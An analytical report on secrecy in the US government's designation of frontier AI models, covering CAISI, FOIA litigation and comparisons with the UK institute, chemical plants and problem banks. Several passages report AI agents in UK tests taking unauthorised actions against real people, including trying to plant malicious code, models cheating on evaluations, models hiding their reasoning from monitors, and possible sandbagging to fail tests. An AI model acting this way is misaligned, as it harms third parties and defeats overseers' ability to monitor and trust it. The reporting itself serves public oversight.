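In the autumn, CAISI became CAISSI, a name that includes "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre still had no permanent head. The White House had removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April after four days in the job, and his successor, Chris Fall, had resigned in July. The head of NIST has been running both organisations.

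*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, November 8, 2026) describes the centre as having "stopped publishing its research". The two July reports show that this isn't true of the whole period since June, but it seems to fit the months after them. Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could now alter or tone down findings to suit the industry, though the story gives no example of this. Others think being closer to Trump could bring the centre more influence and money.

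Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through partners. In October the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 questions it developed with the centre to measure how much models help people with chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested roughly 30 models, which were about 50% accurate on average. The company kept the test data private so that models could not learn the answers. The results are Scale's and are not a government assessment of any particular model.

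### Two requests from Congress

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, was the first to request that publication resume. On June 26, Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office. He argued that open findings help other researchers build on the government's work, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He supported the NSA's role and thought the agency could work with CAISI.

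In his letter, Senator Ted Budd asked officials only to allow publication "to the extent possible". This is a weaker request than the headline of his office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Even an official who thought that almost nothing could safely be published could agree to it. Three weeks later CAISI released the GLM-5.2 report, the sort of work Budd had praised, but there is no evidence that his letter was the reason.

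Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on August 13 to complain that CAISI had no permanent director and no longer reported on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He argued that this was a dangerous time to stop this reporting, because Chinese models might be only three to six months behind American ones and were getting better at spreading the Chinese Communist Party's messages.

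Khanna was right about the missing results. The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation measured how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, but the GLM-5.2 report has no such section and the Kimi K3 assessment covers only cyber capabilities. CAISI may have stopped testing for propaganda, or it may have tested and not published the results. Under the AI Action Plan, it has to publish these evaluations only "as appropriate", so officials decide what to release.

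Khanna asked in his letter why the government had removed the testing notice, blocked the reports and ousted two directors, and whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. The reports give legislators evidence for such questions. When Khanna asked how the department would respond to Kimi K3's weak safeguards, he cited the joint assessment that CAISI had published three weeks earlier.

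He wanted answers by September 1. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent head and was not publishing. The White House did not respond to the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

### What the British institute publishes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was also fairly closed at first. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models in two years, but it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had mainly shared the results with companies and within government. It then published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which combined two years of tests to show how AI abilities were changing. In a factsheet on the report, the UK government said that it wanted to build trust by sharing evidence, and that AISI's findings also went to national security partners and other countries.

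In 2026 the institute published more about individual American models. It released separate reports on the cyber capabilities of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and found that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. On September 28, less than four weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute reported that in simulations Astra made unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. The American government does not appear to have published any findings from its own review of Astra.

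The institute publishes some of its test results only later. In July it compared two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models, and used internal tests from 2025 to show how the gap had changed. The open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

The American and British governments both published results for GLM-5.2, so outsiders could compare them. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities to be similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. That gap is at the lower end of the British range. The agreement makes both estimates more credible, although the two institutes share research and may make some of the same mistakes.

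The companies also publish British findings. Transformer points out that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found less, or the companies may just not have credited it. The British institute also has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. The Associated Press's larger estimate of the funding gap apparently leaves out a federal loan to CAISI.

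### Unauthorised actions during British tests

The institute has also reported an embarrassing incident in its own testing. In July 2026 it was testing seven models on simulated hacking challenges, with some safeguards switched off and access to the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and trick its maintainer into approving the change, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

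The report names the models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. This implies that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so the share of runs is a better measure of how often models went out of bounds than the number of actions.

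The institute accepted some of the blame. It had given the agents open internet access without a system for monitoring them live. It had also set up some tasks incorrectly, which led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But in some runs an agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. The institute could not tell to what extent the agents knew their actions were real, and it warned against assuming that models would behave this way in ordinary use.

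AISI had already reported milder signs of the problem. A week before it discovered the incident, it said that models had cheated in its cyber evaluations by breaking the rules or exceeding the limits of the task, although nobody had prompted them to. After the incident, it promised tighter controls and said it would work with METR, an independent evaluator, on an outside review. In October it published an update on its security and an analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

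### Harder to monitor, and sometimes unnamed

AISI's most recent warning, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), came out on December 2. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. AISI tested whether this still works on models that companies had not yet released. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

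One reason is that models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Without doing so, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when told to, and more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute did not estimate how often models hide their reasoning in normal use.

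The institute named Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2 in these results but identified the newest model it tested only by a code name, DERWENT, and did not disclose its developer. DERWENT got past the monitor less often than Mythos 5.2 but more often than earlier models. The institute may have agreed to withhold the model's identity because the developer had not yet announced it. Readers can still see the overall trend, but a company choosing an AI system can't tell whether it is about to buy DERWENT.

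## Are there good reasons to keep a designation secret?

Officials have good reasons to hide some parts of a designation, especially the tasks in a security test. They have weaker reasons to hide the criteria, or the name of a model that anyone can already use. Secrecy also has disadvantages, mostly for people outside the scheme. The United States faced a similar choice when it ranked chemical plants and troubled banks, and auditors studied the chemical scheme closely.

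### Peter Swire's model of disclosure

Many programmers believe there is "no security through obscurity", because a system gets safer when outsiders can inspect it and report its flaws. Soldiers tend to assume the opposite, since an enemy who knows where the mines are can walk around them. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Swire, a law professor and former chief privacy adviser to the Clinton administration, argues that each side is right under different conditions. He distinguishes four cases, based on how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

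| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: publishing changes little | Open source: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep secret | Information sharing: weigh the two effects, and tell defenders privately if possible |

It also matters how much attackers learn from each attempt. An early draft of Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) compares a hidden pit with a hidden camera. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first trespasser, but then everyone hears about it. A camera can film a hundred trespassers without any of them finding it, unless the owner publishes the pictures. Most computer defences are more like the pit, because hackers can easily attack them again and again. Surveillance is the exception, and *Swire on Disclosure*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog,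 notes that Swire thinks secrecy helps a defender a great deal there.

### What a published test would reveal

The NSA's benchmark presumably includes attack techniques that the agency knows how to recognise. If the agency published the tasks, a foreign intelligence service could look for missing techniques and use those. Some tasks might also depend on software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Even Hickok, who strongly criticises Trump's order, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

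Some evidence suggests that attackers use what they read. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a 2015 study, compared attacks on software flaws that researchers had disclosed in full with attacks on flaws they had disclosed in a limited way. After full disclosure, the risk of a first attack was higher, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the potential targets.

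The best reply is that this argument justifies secrecy only for the tasks and the detailed results. OpenAI has published a description of its top category of cyber capability, and a foreign spy would learn almost nothing about the NSA's methods from a similar description in an American rule.

Some people go further and argue that publishing the tasks themselves would help defenders more than attackers, as often happens with software flaws. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* warns against assuming the same of AI research. Whether publication helps defenders more depends on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would have found the information anyway. A software company can usually fix a flaw once someone reports it, but there may be no quick fix for a general method of attack. If a benchmark task uses an unfixed flaw, officials can tell the software's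 maker privately, which protects users better than publishing the task or saying nothing.

A classified benchmark can work like Swire's camera, letting officials test many models without revealing the tasks. But if officials sent the tasks to a developer's own servers, the developer could record them. Publishing a model's result on every task could also reveal what the benchmark tests.

### Training to the test

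Developers usually want high scores on benchmarks, and if they know the questions, they can train a model on the answers. This can also happen by accident, because the huge amounts of internet text used to train models may include a published test. But when a model could be designated a covered frontier model, a high score can delay its release, so a developer might prefer to train it to fail the known tasks while keeping its other hacking abilities.

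Private tasks make both kinds of cheating harder. GLM-5.2's weak result on CAISI's unpublished software test shows why evaluators want some questions that developers haven't seen, though it doesn't prove that Z.ai trained on public tests.

The case for hiding the threshold is weaker. Suppose the threshold is 70 out of 100 and a developer deliberately stops at 69. If the test is good, its model is less capable than one that scores 75, and the rule has worked, much as a speed limit works when someone drives just below it. The rule fails if the developer can lower the score without lowering the model's ability, but to do that it would need to know something about the tasks. Keeping the tasks secret therefore prevents most of the manipulation that a secret threshold is meant to prevent.

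The threshold is also hard to keep from the companies that would be most able to exploit it. Suppose a large developer's own tests predict its benchmark scores well, and it asks officials about several versions of its models. Each answer, "covered" or "not covered", can halve the range in which the threshold might lie. After seven answers, the range would be:

100 ÷ 2^7 ≈ 0.8 points

Real tests are noisier than this, and a developer won't have versions at exactly the right levels of ability. Officials can also move the threshold. Still, a company that submits several models a year would gradually learn roughly where the threshold is, while a newcomer would have no idea.

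The EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations is public, so a developer can keep a model just below it, but the Commission can designate the model anyway.

### The mosaic argument

Governments also argue that harmless facts can become harmful when combined. Just Security describes this "mosaic theory" as a basic principle of intelligence gathering, and reports that the US government has used it more often to resist FOIA requests since the September 11 attacks.

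The theory fits frontier AI quite well because there are few frontier models. Suppose the government published only the number of covered models each month, and the number rose from two to three in a month when only one American company finished a very capable closed model. Most people in the industry could guess which model had been added. People can already make some guesses of this kind from the dates of the withheld emails in Protect Democracy's lawsuit.

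Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, points out that the theory is uncontroversial as a fact about the world, but that governments usually offer it as an argument. David Pozen, who later wrote about deep secrets, criticised the theory in 2005 as a law student. He argued that it is by its nature especially prone to abuse, according to *Sum of Its Parts*, a WNYC Studios radio programme that interviewed him. The risk arises because almost any fact could be part of a larger picture, and only the agency knows the other parts. A person who asks for one entry on a list can't prove that it is harmless, and an agency could use the same argument to withhold every entry.

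The mosaic theory is more convincing if an agency has to say what picture would emerge and what harm would follow. In the example of the monthly count, an adversary would learn that the US government considers a particular model good at hacking. That would do little harm if the developer has already said so in public, but it could do the developer considerable harm if the model is still a secret. An adversary could also use several years of scores on each type of attack to work out which abilities the government measures well and which it has neglected. The mosaic argument is therefore a much better reason to withhold detailed results than to withhold the name of a famous model.

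### Early users as targets

The trusted partners may have access to a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers before most defenders have had a chance to prepare for it. A thief who can't get into the developer's own systems might find it easier to trick an employee of a partner, and would need only one weak partner to succeed. Some partners may run critical infrastructure, so attackers could also use a list of partners to choose which power companies or banks to target.

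This danger doesn't last long for any one model. The companies that previewed GPT-5.6, for example, had it only 13 days before the public did. A list published after the launch would have been of little use to a thief seeking early access to that model. It might have been more useful for the next model if officials tended to choose the same partners. That is a reason to delay publishing the list for a while, but not to keep it secret permanently.

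Some partners might also want to be named. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that a company may gain more commercially from being named as a trusted partner than it loses. If so, the government could ask each partner whether it wants to stay anonymous instead of assuming that all of them do. Officials could still refuse to name a partner where they had evidence of a threat.

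### Would companies share less?

The US framework is voluntary, so the government relies on developers to show it their unreleased models. A developer that does so risks losing valuable secrets, including how it built a model, what the model can do and when it will go on sale. If competitors could get those details through a records request, the developer might submit a model at the last moment or not at all. Officials would then know less about the models that worry them most.

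The UK AI Security Institute's experience suggests that companies will tolerate quite a lot of publicity. The institute named Mythos 5 in its report on unauthorised actions, and companies still gave it unreleased models afterwards. It withheld the identity of the model it called DERWENT, so companies may expect some confidentiality in return for access, but they evidently don't require the institute to keep all its findings secret.

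American developers have other reasons to cooperate. RUSI mentions the commercial value of a close relationship with the government, and Commerce's June letter to Anthropic showed how a dispute could hurt a developer. No one has measured how many companies would withdraw if officials published more, and officials have a motive to exaggerate the number.

Confidentiality can also weaken the incentive to fix problems. In 2001 Congress was considering a FOIA exemption to encourage companies to tell the government about security risks. Swire doubted that the bill gave suppliers of weak products enough reason to improve them. Similarly, if customers never learn that an AI model did badly in a government review, its developer may have less reason to improve it.

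Exempting information from FOIA doesn't protect it from theft. Trump's order also creates a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can share information about software flaws. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* warns that such sensitive technical data could become a new target for espionage. A company worried about leaks might therefore care more about the government's computer security than about what the government plans to publish.

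### A different answer for each part

Swire developed his model for computer and network security, but it also works for designations if "attackers" includes foreign spies, criminals, and developers who want to cheat the test, and "defenders" includes people who protect computer systems and anyone trying to check that the scheme works properly. The ratings in this table are judgements, not measurements.

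| Part of the scheme | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Swire's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Low | High | Open source |
| Test items | High | Low | Military |
| Threshold | Low if the test items stay secret | Moderate | Mostly open source |
| Name of an unreleased model | Moderate | High for a few organisations | Information sharing |
| Name of a released model | Low | Moderate | Open source |
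| Summary assessment | Usually low | High | Open source |
| Task-by-task results | High | Moderate | Military or information sharing |

The criteria for a designation are the easiest part to publish. Stating that a covered model must be able to attack well-defended networks by itself doesn't reveal how to carry out an attack, and developers can use the statement to decide whether to call the NSA. Secrecy is easiest to defend for the test items, since most hospitals and banks could make little use of them.

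The value of a published threshold depends on what else is public. A threshold of seventy points means nothing to someone who doesn't know what the benchmark measures or how any model has scored. If they also had a rough description of the tasks and an overall score for each model, outsiders could check whether officials had treated two models alike.

Whether to keep a designated model's name secret depends on whether the developer has released the model. Before release, the name may be a trade secret, and thieves may learn from it which company to attack. After release, any customer can try the model, and developers advertise their best ones. The public would still learn from the designation that the government's own tests confirmed the danger.

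Officials may sometimes have to publish an assessment that helps both attackers and defenders. The American and British report on Kimi K3, for example, revealed to criminals as well as companies that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks. But Moonshot was about to let everyone download the model, and criminals could soon have discovered this ability by trying it. The report gave defenders a few days' notice while adding fairly little to the risk.

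Swire's conclusions also explain why private warnings are often not enough. Secrecy suits an army, which can recognise its own soldiers and order them to change their defences. Disclosure is more useful when many independent users need the information and no one can reach only the friendly ones or order them to act. These conditions broadly describe American hospitals, local utilities and small banks. Officials who brief 20 trusted partners in a secure room can't also reach everyone who might face an attack from the same model.

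### What secrecy costs outsiders

Secrecy makes it hard to notice favouritism or mistakes. Suppose the threshold is 70 and two rival models each score 72, but officials designate only one. The designated model's developer loses weeks while its rival launches immediately. Neither company knows the other's score, and the public doesn't know either score. Hickok points out that smaller AI companies, academics and journalists can't find out what the threshold is, how officials set it or whether they apply it consistently. She contrasts this with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where agencies publish at least some of their criteria or leave records that others can eventually examine.

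Biometric Update accepts that the government may need to classify some details. But it notes that the order doesn't require public criteria, an unclassified summary of results or any way to challenge a designation. A government could provide all three while keeping every task in the benchmark secret. Swire expected agencies to keep too much secret about computer security because, unlike most companies, they don't face market pressure. Their staff may get into trouble for releasing something harmful, but rarely for withholding something useful.

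The harm to people who defend computers is harder to judge. A hospital's security team that knew a covered model would become public in two weeks could bring forward urgent repairs or cancel leave. But much of the necessary work doesn't depend on any designation. RUSI worries that attention to frontier models will distract organisations from basic measures such as secure logins, resistance to phishing and checks on software suppliers. A hospital that neglects these is in danger from much weaker models too. Public designations would mostly help organisations that already do the basics and need to decide what to do first.

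Smaller developers have a more definite complaint. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported in August that officials would give the framework's details only to companies taking part. Suppose a start-up has enough money to operate for six months without new income. It can launch its model as soon as it is ready if the model isn't covered, but if it is covered, the start-up might join the review and launch ten weeks later, as in the example of Heron. It could ask officials whether the model is covered, but it can't read the terms before deciding whether to ask. Large developers commented on a draft and attended the briefing. According to Biometric Update, early access could increase the advantage established firms already have.

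Axios reported that it was also unclear whether any foreign government, even an ally, could be a trusted partner. Hickok doubts that many governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use, or that foreign businesses will want to depend on models that the US government can switch off overnight. RUSI contrasts the classified threshold with the EU's published law, which sets out its powers to request information from developers and evaluate their models.

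Other countries seem to want to depend less on American models. RUSI mentions a European package on technological sovereignty, a planned British "sovereign" model backed by companies such as BAE Systems, and Singapore's decision to build on Qwen, a Chinese open model. But it is hard to blame secrecy for much of this. Some of these projects began before the order, and the biggest shock to allies, the sudden loss of Fable and Mythos in June, was public. A published threshold wouldn't have prevented that loss, although published rules for cutting off access might have made it less alarming.

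### Chemical plants in four tiers

The Department of Homeland Security began ranking American chemical plants by terrorism risk in 2007. The first stage was public. The department listed 322 chemicals with a threshold quantity for each, and any site that held more than the threshold had to complete an online survey, unless the law excluded it. The department then scored the site on its vulnerability, the likely consequences of an attack and the terrorist threat. It placed high-risk sites in one of four tiers, with Tier 1 the most dangerous.

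By February 2018 the department had assessed 29,195 sites using a revised method and put 3,500 of them (12%) in a tier. These figures come from *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

The department told each plant its tier but withheld it from the public. CISA's *Safeguarding Information Designated as Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* (2008) protects even the finding that a plant is high-risk. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical-terrorism vulnerability information* (2024), the department could not release protected records to people without a "need to know", despite FOIA. This protection was separate from formal classification, and it didn't cover a plant's ordinary stock records, even if the plant later copied the same numbers into a protected survey. A terrorist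 could therefore find out that a plant held a lot of chlorine but not which tier the government had put the plant in.

Auditors found serious problems with the ranking. In 2013 GAO reported that the method treated every plant as equally vulnerable and used no information about terrorist threats for 90% of the plants in a tier. The department later corrected these faults and reassessed the plants. GAO's 2018 figures imply the following results for the 2,776 reassessed plants that had previously been in a tier:

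| Result of the new method | Plants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in the same tier | 1,001 | 36% |
| Moved to a different tier | 1,345 | 48% |
| Left the tiers altogether | 430 | 15% |

The department also assigned tiers to another 889 plants that it had left out before. Some plants had changed their stocks, but three of the four main causes officials gave for the changes were improvements in the method. This suggests that the department had probably put many plants in the wrong tier for years.

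Plants also gave the department bad data. Sites with toxic chemicals had to report how far a dangerous cloud could travel. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015) recalculated this distance for a random sample and estimated that more than 2,700 of about 6,400 such sites, or 44%, had got it wrong. One site reported 0.9 miles when the correct distance was 2.4, which makes the area at risk about seven times as large. The 44% is the low end of the margin of error, and GAO's later report gives a central estimate of 4,173 sites, or about 65%.

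GAO also found the kind of uneven treatment that worries critics of the AI order. By February 2015, inspectors had found that 34 of 69 plants had missed deadlines for security measures they had promised. Officials gave some plants more time than others and scheduled follow-up inspections for only some. The differences may have been reasonable, but the department had no written procedure to check them against. In 2018, three of the eleven trade associations GAO interviewed still complained that inspectors applied the standards inconsistently.

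Secrecy is not to blame for all of this. Departments make mistakes in public schemes too, and a public list of tiers would not by itself have corrected a miscalculated distance. GAO's auditors found the errors because they had access to the protected data. But local residents and independent chemists could not check for errors themselves, and the faulty method stayed in use for about nine years.

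Secrecy more clearly harmed emergency planning. GAO interviewed 15 local emergency planning committees, which include firefighters and other responders, in areas with 373 high-risk plants. Eleven didn't know which local plants were in the programme. Thirteen had no access to its data, although the rules allowed access for officials with a need to know. The department had built an online portal for sharing the data, but only 14 local accounts nationwide gave access to the names and quantities of chemicals at these plants, while there were more than 3,000 such committees.

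This could have been dangerous in a fire. The separate public reports the committees relied on may have omitted more than 200 of the programme's chemicals, and about 32% of high-risk plants held at least one of them. One example is aluminium powder, which gives off flammable gas when it touches water, so firefighters need to use sand or a dry chemical instead. GAO didn't link any deaths to missing tier information, but it found that most of the committees that lacked the data thought it would be helpful or critical to have.

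Nobody knows whether the secrecy prevented an attack. The department did not measure how much its programme reduced plants' vulnerability, which GAO asked it to do in 2018. After Congress let the programme lapse on July 28, 2023, CISA could no longer enforce its rules at about 3,300 high-risk plants, according to the official notice in Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Expiration Notice* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* reports that some members of Congress questioned the programme's effectiveness, cost and overlap with other rules. Its supporters had little evidence that it worked, though better evidence might not have saved it.

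The case for secrecy was stronger for chemical plants than it is for released AI models. A plant can't move and may stay dangerous for decades, so a terrorist could use an old list of Tier 1 plants for years. A list of the most capable AI models is out of date within months, and hackers can compare released models themselves. Unreleased models are more like the plants, because a thief may not know which company has the one most worth stealing.

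The chemical scheme was also more open than the American AI scheme is now. Anyone could read its rules, its screening thresholds and the number of plants in the programme, and GAO could publish detailed criticism without naming any plants. Plant owners routinely knew their own tiers, whereas an AI developer learns its model's status only if it asks or officials decide to tell it.

### Problem banks

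American bank regulators publish more about their secret list. Examiners rate each bank from 1, the strongest, to 5, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) counts those rated 4 or 5 as "problem banks". Every quarter it publishes the number of problem banks and their total assets, but not their names.

Bank regulators keep the names of problem banks secret because naming a weak bank can destroy it. Suppose a bank has $90 million in deposits, $15 million in cash and loans worth $85 million. Its $100 million in assets is more than enough to repay everyone if it can wait for borrowers to pay. But if officials name it as a problem bank and all its depositors ask for their money at once, it has to sell its loans in a hurry. If it gets only $70 million for them, it has $85 million in total, which is $5 million less than it owes depositors, and the announcement has made a solvent bank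 fail. Deposit insurance makes such panics less likely, but it doesn't cover very large deposits in full.

In 1932, during the Great Depression, Congress made the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender to struggling banks, report which banks had borrowed from it, and newspapers published the names. Banks became more reluctant to ask for help because depositors could take a loan as a sign of weakness. If a regulator named problem banks today, banks might become less frank with its examiners.

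The published totals still let the public see whether trouble is growing, and they sometimes disclose something about a single bank. At the end of 2022 the FDIC counted 39 problem banks with combined assets of about $47 billion. Silicon Valley Bank alone had about $209 billion, so it couldn't have been on the list. That inference is a small example of the mosaic argument. When the bank collapsed the following March, outsiders could see from the totals that the list had missed one of the largest bank failures in American history, which shows why totals are worth publishing.

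Publishing a designation can start a run on a bank, but it doesn't change what an AI model can do. If officials announce that a model is good at hacking, some customers may leave and others may be impressed, but the model's hacking ability stays the same. An announcement could cause something like a bank run if it revealed a dangerous ability that nobody else had noticed in a model already on sale. Criminals might rush to use the ability before the developer could add safeguards. Officials would have a good reason to stay silent in that case, but only until the developer had fixed the problem.

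Publishing only the total would also conceal much less in AI than in banking. There were 39 problem banks among more than 4,000 others, so depositors who knew only the number had no reason to suspect any particular bank. Only a handful of American companies make models that might pass the NSA's threshold, and if the government announced that it had designated three, most experts could probably name them.

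## Who can check a designation that the public cannot see?

A nonprofit has filed a FOIA request for the rules on covered frontier models, Anthropic has fought a different designation in two courts, and members of Congress have written letters and promised subpoenas. The government has not yet published the framework, but the lawsuits have made officials put some of their reasons in writing. The Congress elected in November will have much stronger powers to demand documents than Democratic members of Congress have now.

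### Protect Democracy's request

On August 7, 2026, four days after reporters learned that the framework was finished, Protect Democracy wrote to ONCD, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asks for the framework's text and legal basis, and which companies officials had invited or considered. It also asks for the terms, participants and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that officials set up under the same order.

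An agency normally has 20 working days to answer such a request. A requester can ask for faster processing if its main work is informing the public and the matter is urgent. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), ONCD was the only office to address the substance of the request in August, and said it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy appealed, heard nothing, and sued on September 1. It asked the court to order the agencies to finish their searches by September 15 and to hand over the records, or justify withholding them, by September 30.

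Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) gives three reasons for urgency. GOLD EAGLE relies on liability protections in a 2015 cybersecurity law that were due to expire on September 30, so Congress would soon have to decide whether to renew them without knowing how the clearinghouse worked. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, so a ruling after a normal lawsuit could come too late for several of them. Researchers studying how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face couldn't tell whether the government's review tests for that kind of behaviour.

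The group did not ask for classified information, and it states in its complaint that the benchmark and threshold "are not the subject of these requests". Even if the group won everything it asked for, the public would learn how the review works and who the trusted partners are, but not what score makes a model covered.

The first records came from the White House science office in September. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had redacted nearly everything in the 132 pages. He learned little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

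On September 15 the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request, according to Bot Mutiny. It stopped asking for the names of all the companies in the two programmes but still wanted the framework's text, the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the legal basis for both, and the documents identifying the trusted partners. On October 30 ONCD, answering for all four agencies, withheld every page. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes the refusal as coming despite the agreement to narrow the request, but narrowing a request doesn't oblige an agency to release what remains.

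### The 60 withheld pages

The table summarises the Vaughn index, which Protect Democracy has posted online.

| Record | Date (2026) | Pages | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

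The index lists no terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE. The agencies may not have given companies any written terms, or they may have missed the terms in their search.

It is strange that the government cites the draft order as the record covering the legal basis for both programmes. The draft is more than two months older than the finished framework and, according to the index, includes a discussion of authorities between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. If the search was thorough, the agencies may have no later document explaining why they think the finished framework is lawful.

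Judges are supposed to decide FOIA cases afresh. Under the usual standard, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado summarises it, the agency has to justify withholding a record and the court reads the exemptions narrowly. But the government needs only one valid exemption to withhold a passage, so Protect Democracy has to defeat all three exemptions to get the framework.

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret. In a case about the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, summarised by the Justice Department (2025), Exemptions 1 and 3 both depended on whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. ONCD relies instead on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government, such as a technical description of an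 attack. A customer's name doesn't obviously fit either term, and the government wrote the framework itself. At least for the framework, its Exemption 3 claim looks like the government's weakest.

Exemption 4 protects "commercial or financial information obtained from a person and privileged or confidential", as quoted in *American Small Business League v. Department of Defense*. A "person" can be a company, and a confidential customer list is a typical example of the information it covers. But officials sent the withheld messages to the labs, and the messages identify the partners that the government had cleared. Protect Democracy could argue that the clearance is the government's own decision, not information it obtained from a company. The government could reply that the partners' names still came from the company's list.

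Exemption 5 covers communications within or between agencies that a private party couldn't normally obtain in a lawsuit. It fits the draft order well because it is meant to protect drafts and lawyers' advice. The framework is harder to withhold because the privilege for internal deliberation doesn't protect a final policy. The government probably needs the broader privilege for presidential communications. In another 2025 decision, the D.C. Circuit confirmed that this privilege covers whole documents, including final ones. If it applied to the framework, the government wouldn't have to release even the harmless paragraphs.

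Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has filed his own request for the framework. He argues that ONCD and the agencies carrying out the order cannot claim executive privilege. That is too simple, because the D.C. Circuit also held that material an agency sends to the president's office can be privileged. But officials went through the framework with several AI companies, which have their own interests and are not part of any agency. It is hard to see how a text written for those companies to follow can also be confidential advice to the president.

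### From "unclassified" to Exemption 1

In the August 3 remark about not broadcasting such things to everyone, a White House official suggested that the framework was unclassified. Less than three months later, the government withheld it under the exemption for classified records, writing that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That phrase falls between the official definitions of Secret ("serious damage") and Top Secret ("exceptionally grave damage"), so it doesn't show how highly officials classified the text.

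Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, sets the rules for classifying information. An official with the authority to classify must decide that the information belongs to a listed category, such as intelligence methods or weaknesses in critical systems, and must be able to describe the damage its release could do. Officials who have significant doubts shouldn't classify it. They also may not classify information to hide a violation of the law or avoid embarrassment.

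The official who spoke to Axios may have meant only that most of the framework was unclassified. A document can contain both classified and unclassified paragraphs, and officials are supposed to mark each one. According to Axios, the framework was meant to explain how the government guards models against hackers and insiders, and a few of those details could plausibly be classified. But Exemption 1 would then protect only the classified paragraphs, and the government would need other exemptions to withhold the rest of the seven pages.

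Officials may also have classified the text later. The rules allow this even after someone has requested a record under FOIA, as long as the government has not officially released the information to the public. The agency head, the deputy head or a designated senior official must take part in or direct the decision and consider each document separately, which isn't hard for one seven-page text. A judge would still want to know who classified it and when.

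The August 4 briefing for AI companies, which Axios reported, is awkward for the government whether or not the text was already classified that day. If it was, everyone who saw the classified parts had to have a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the information. If it wasn't, officials later classified something they had already shown to outsiders, which is not necessarily unlawful but makes it harder to believe that releasing the text would do grave damage.

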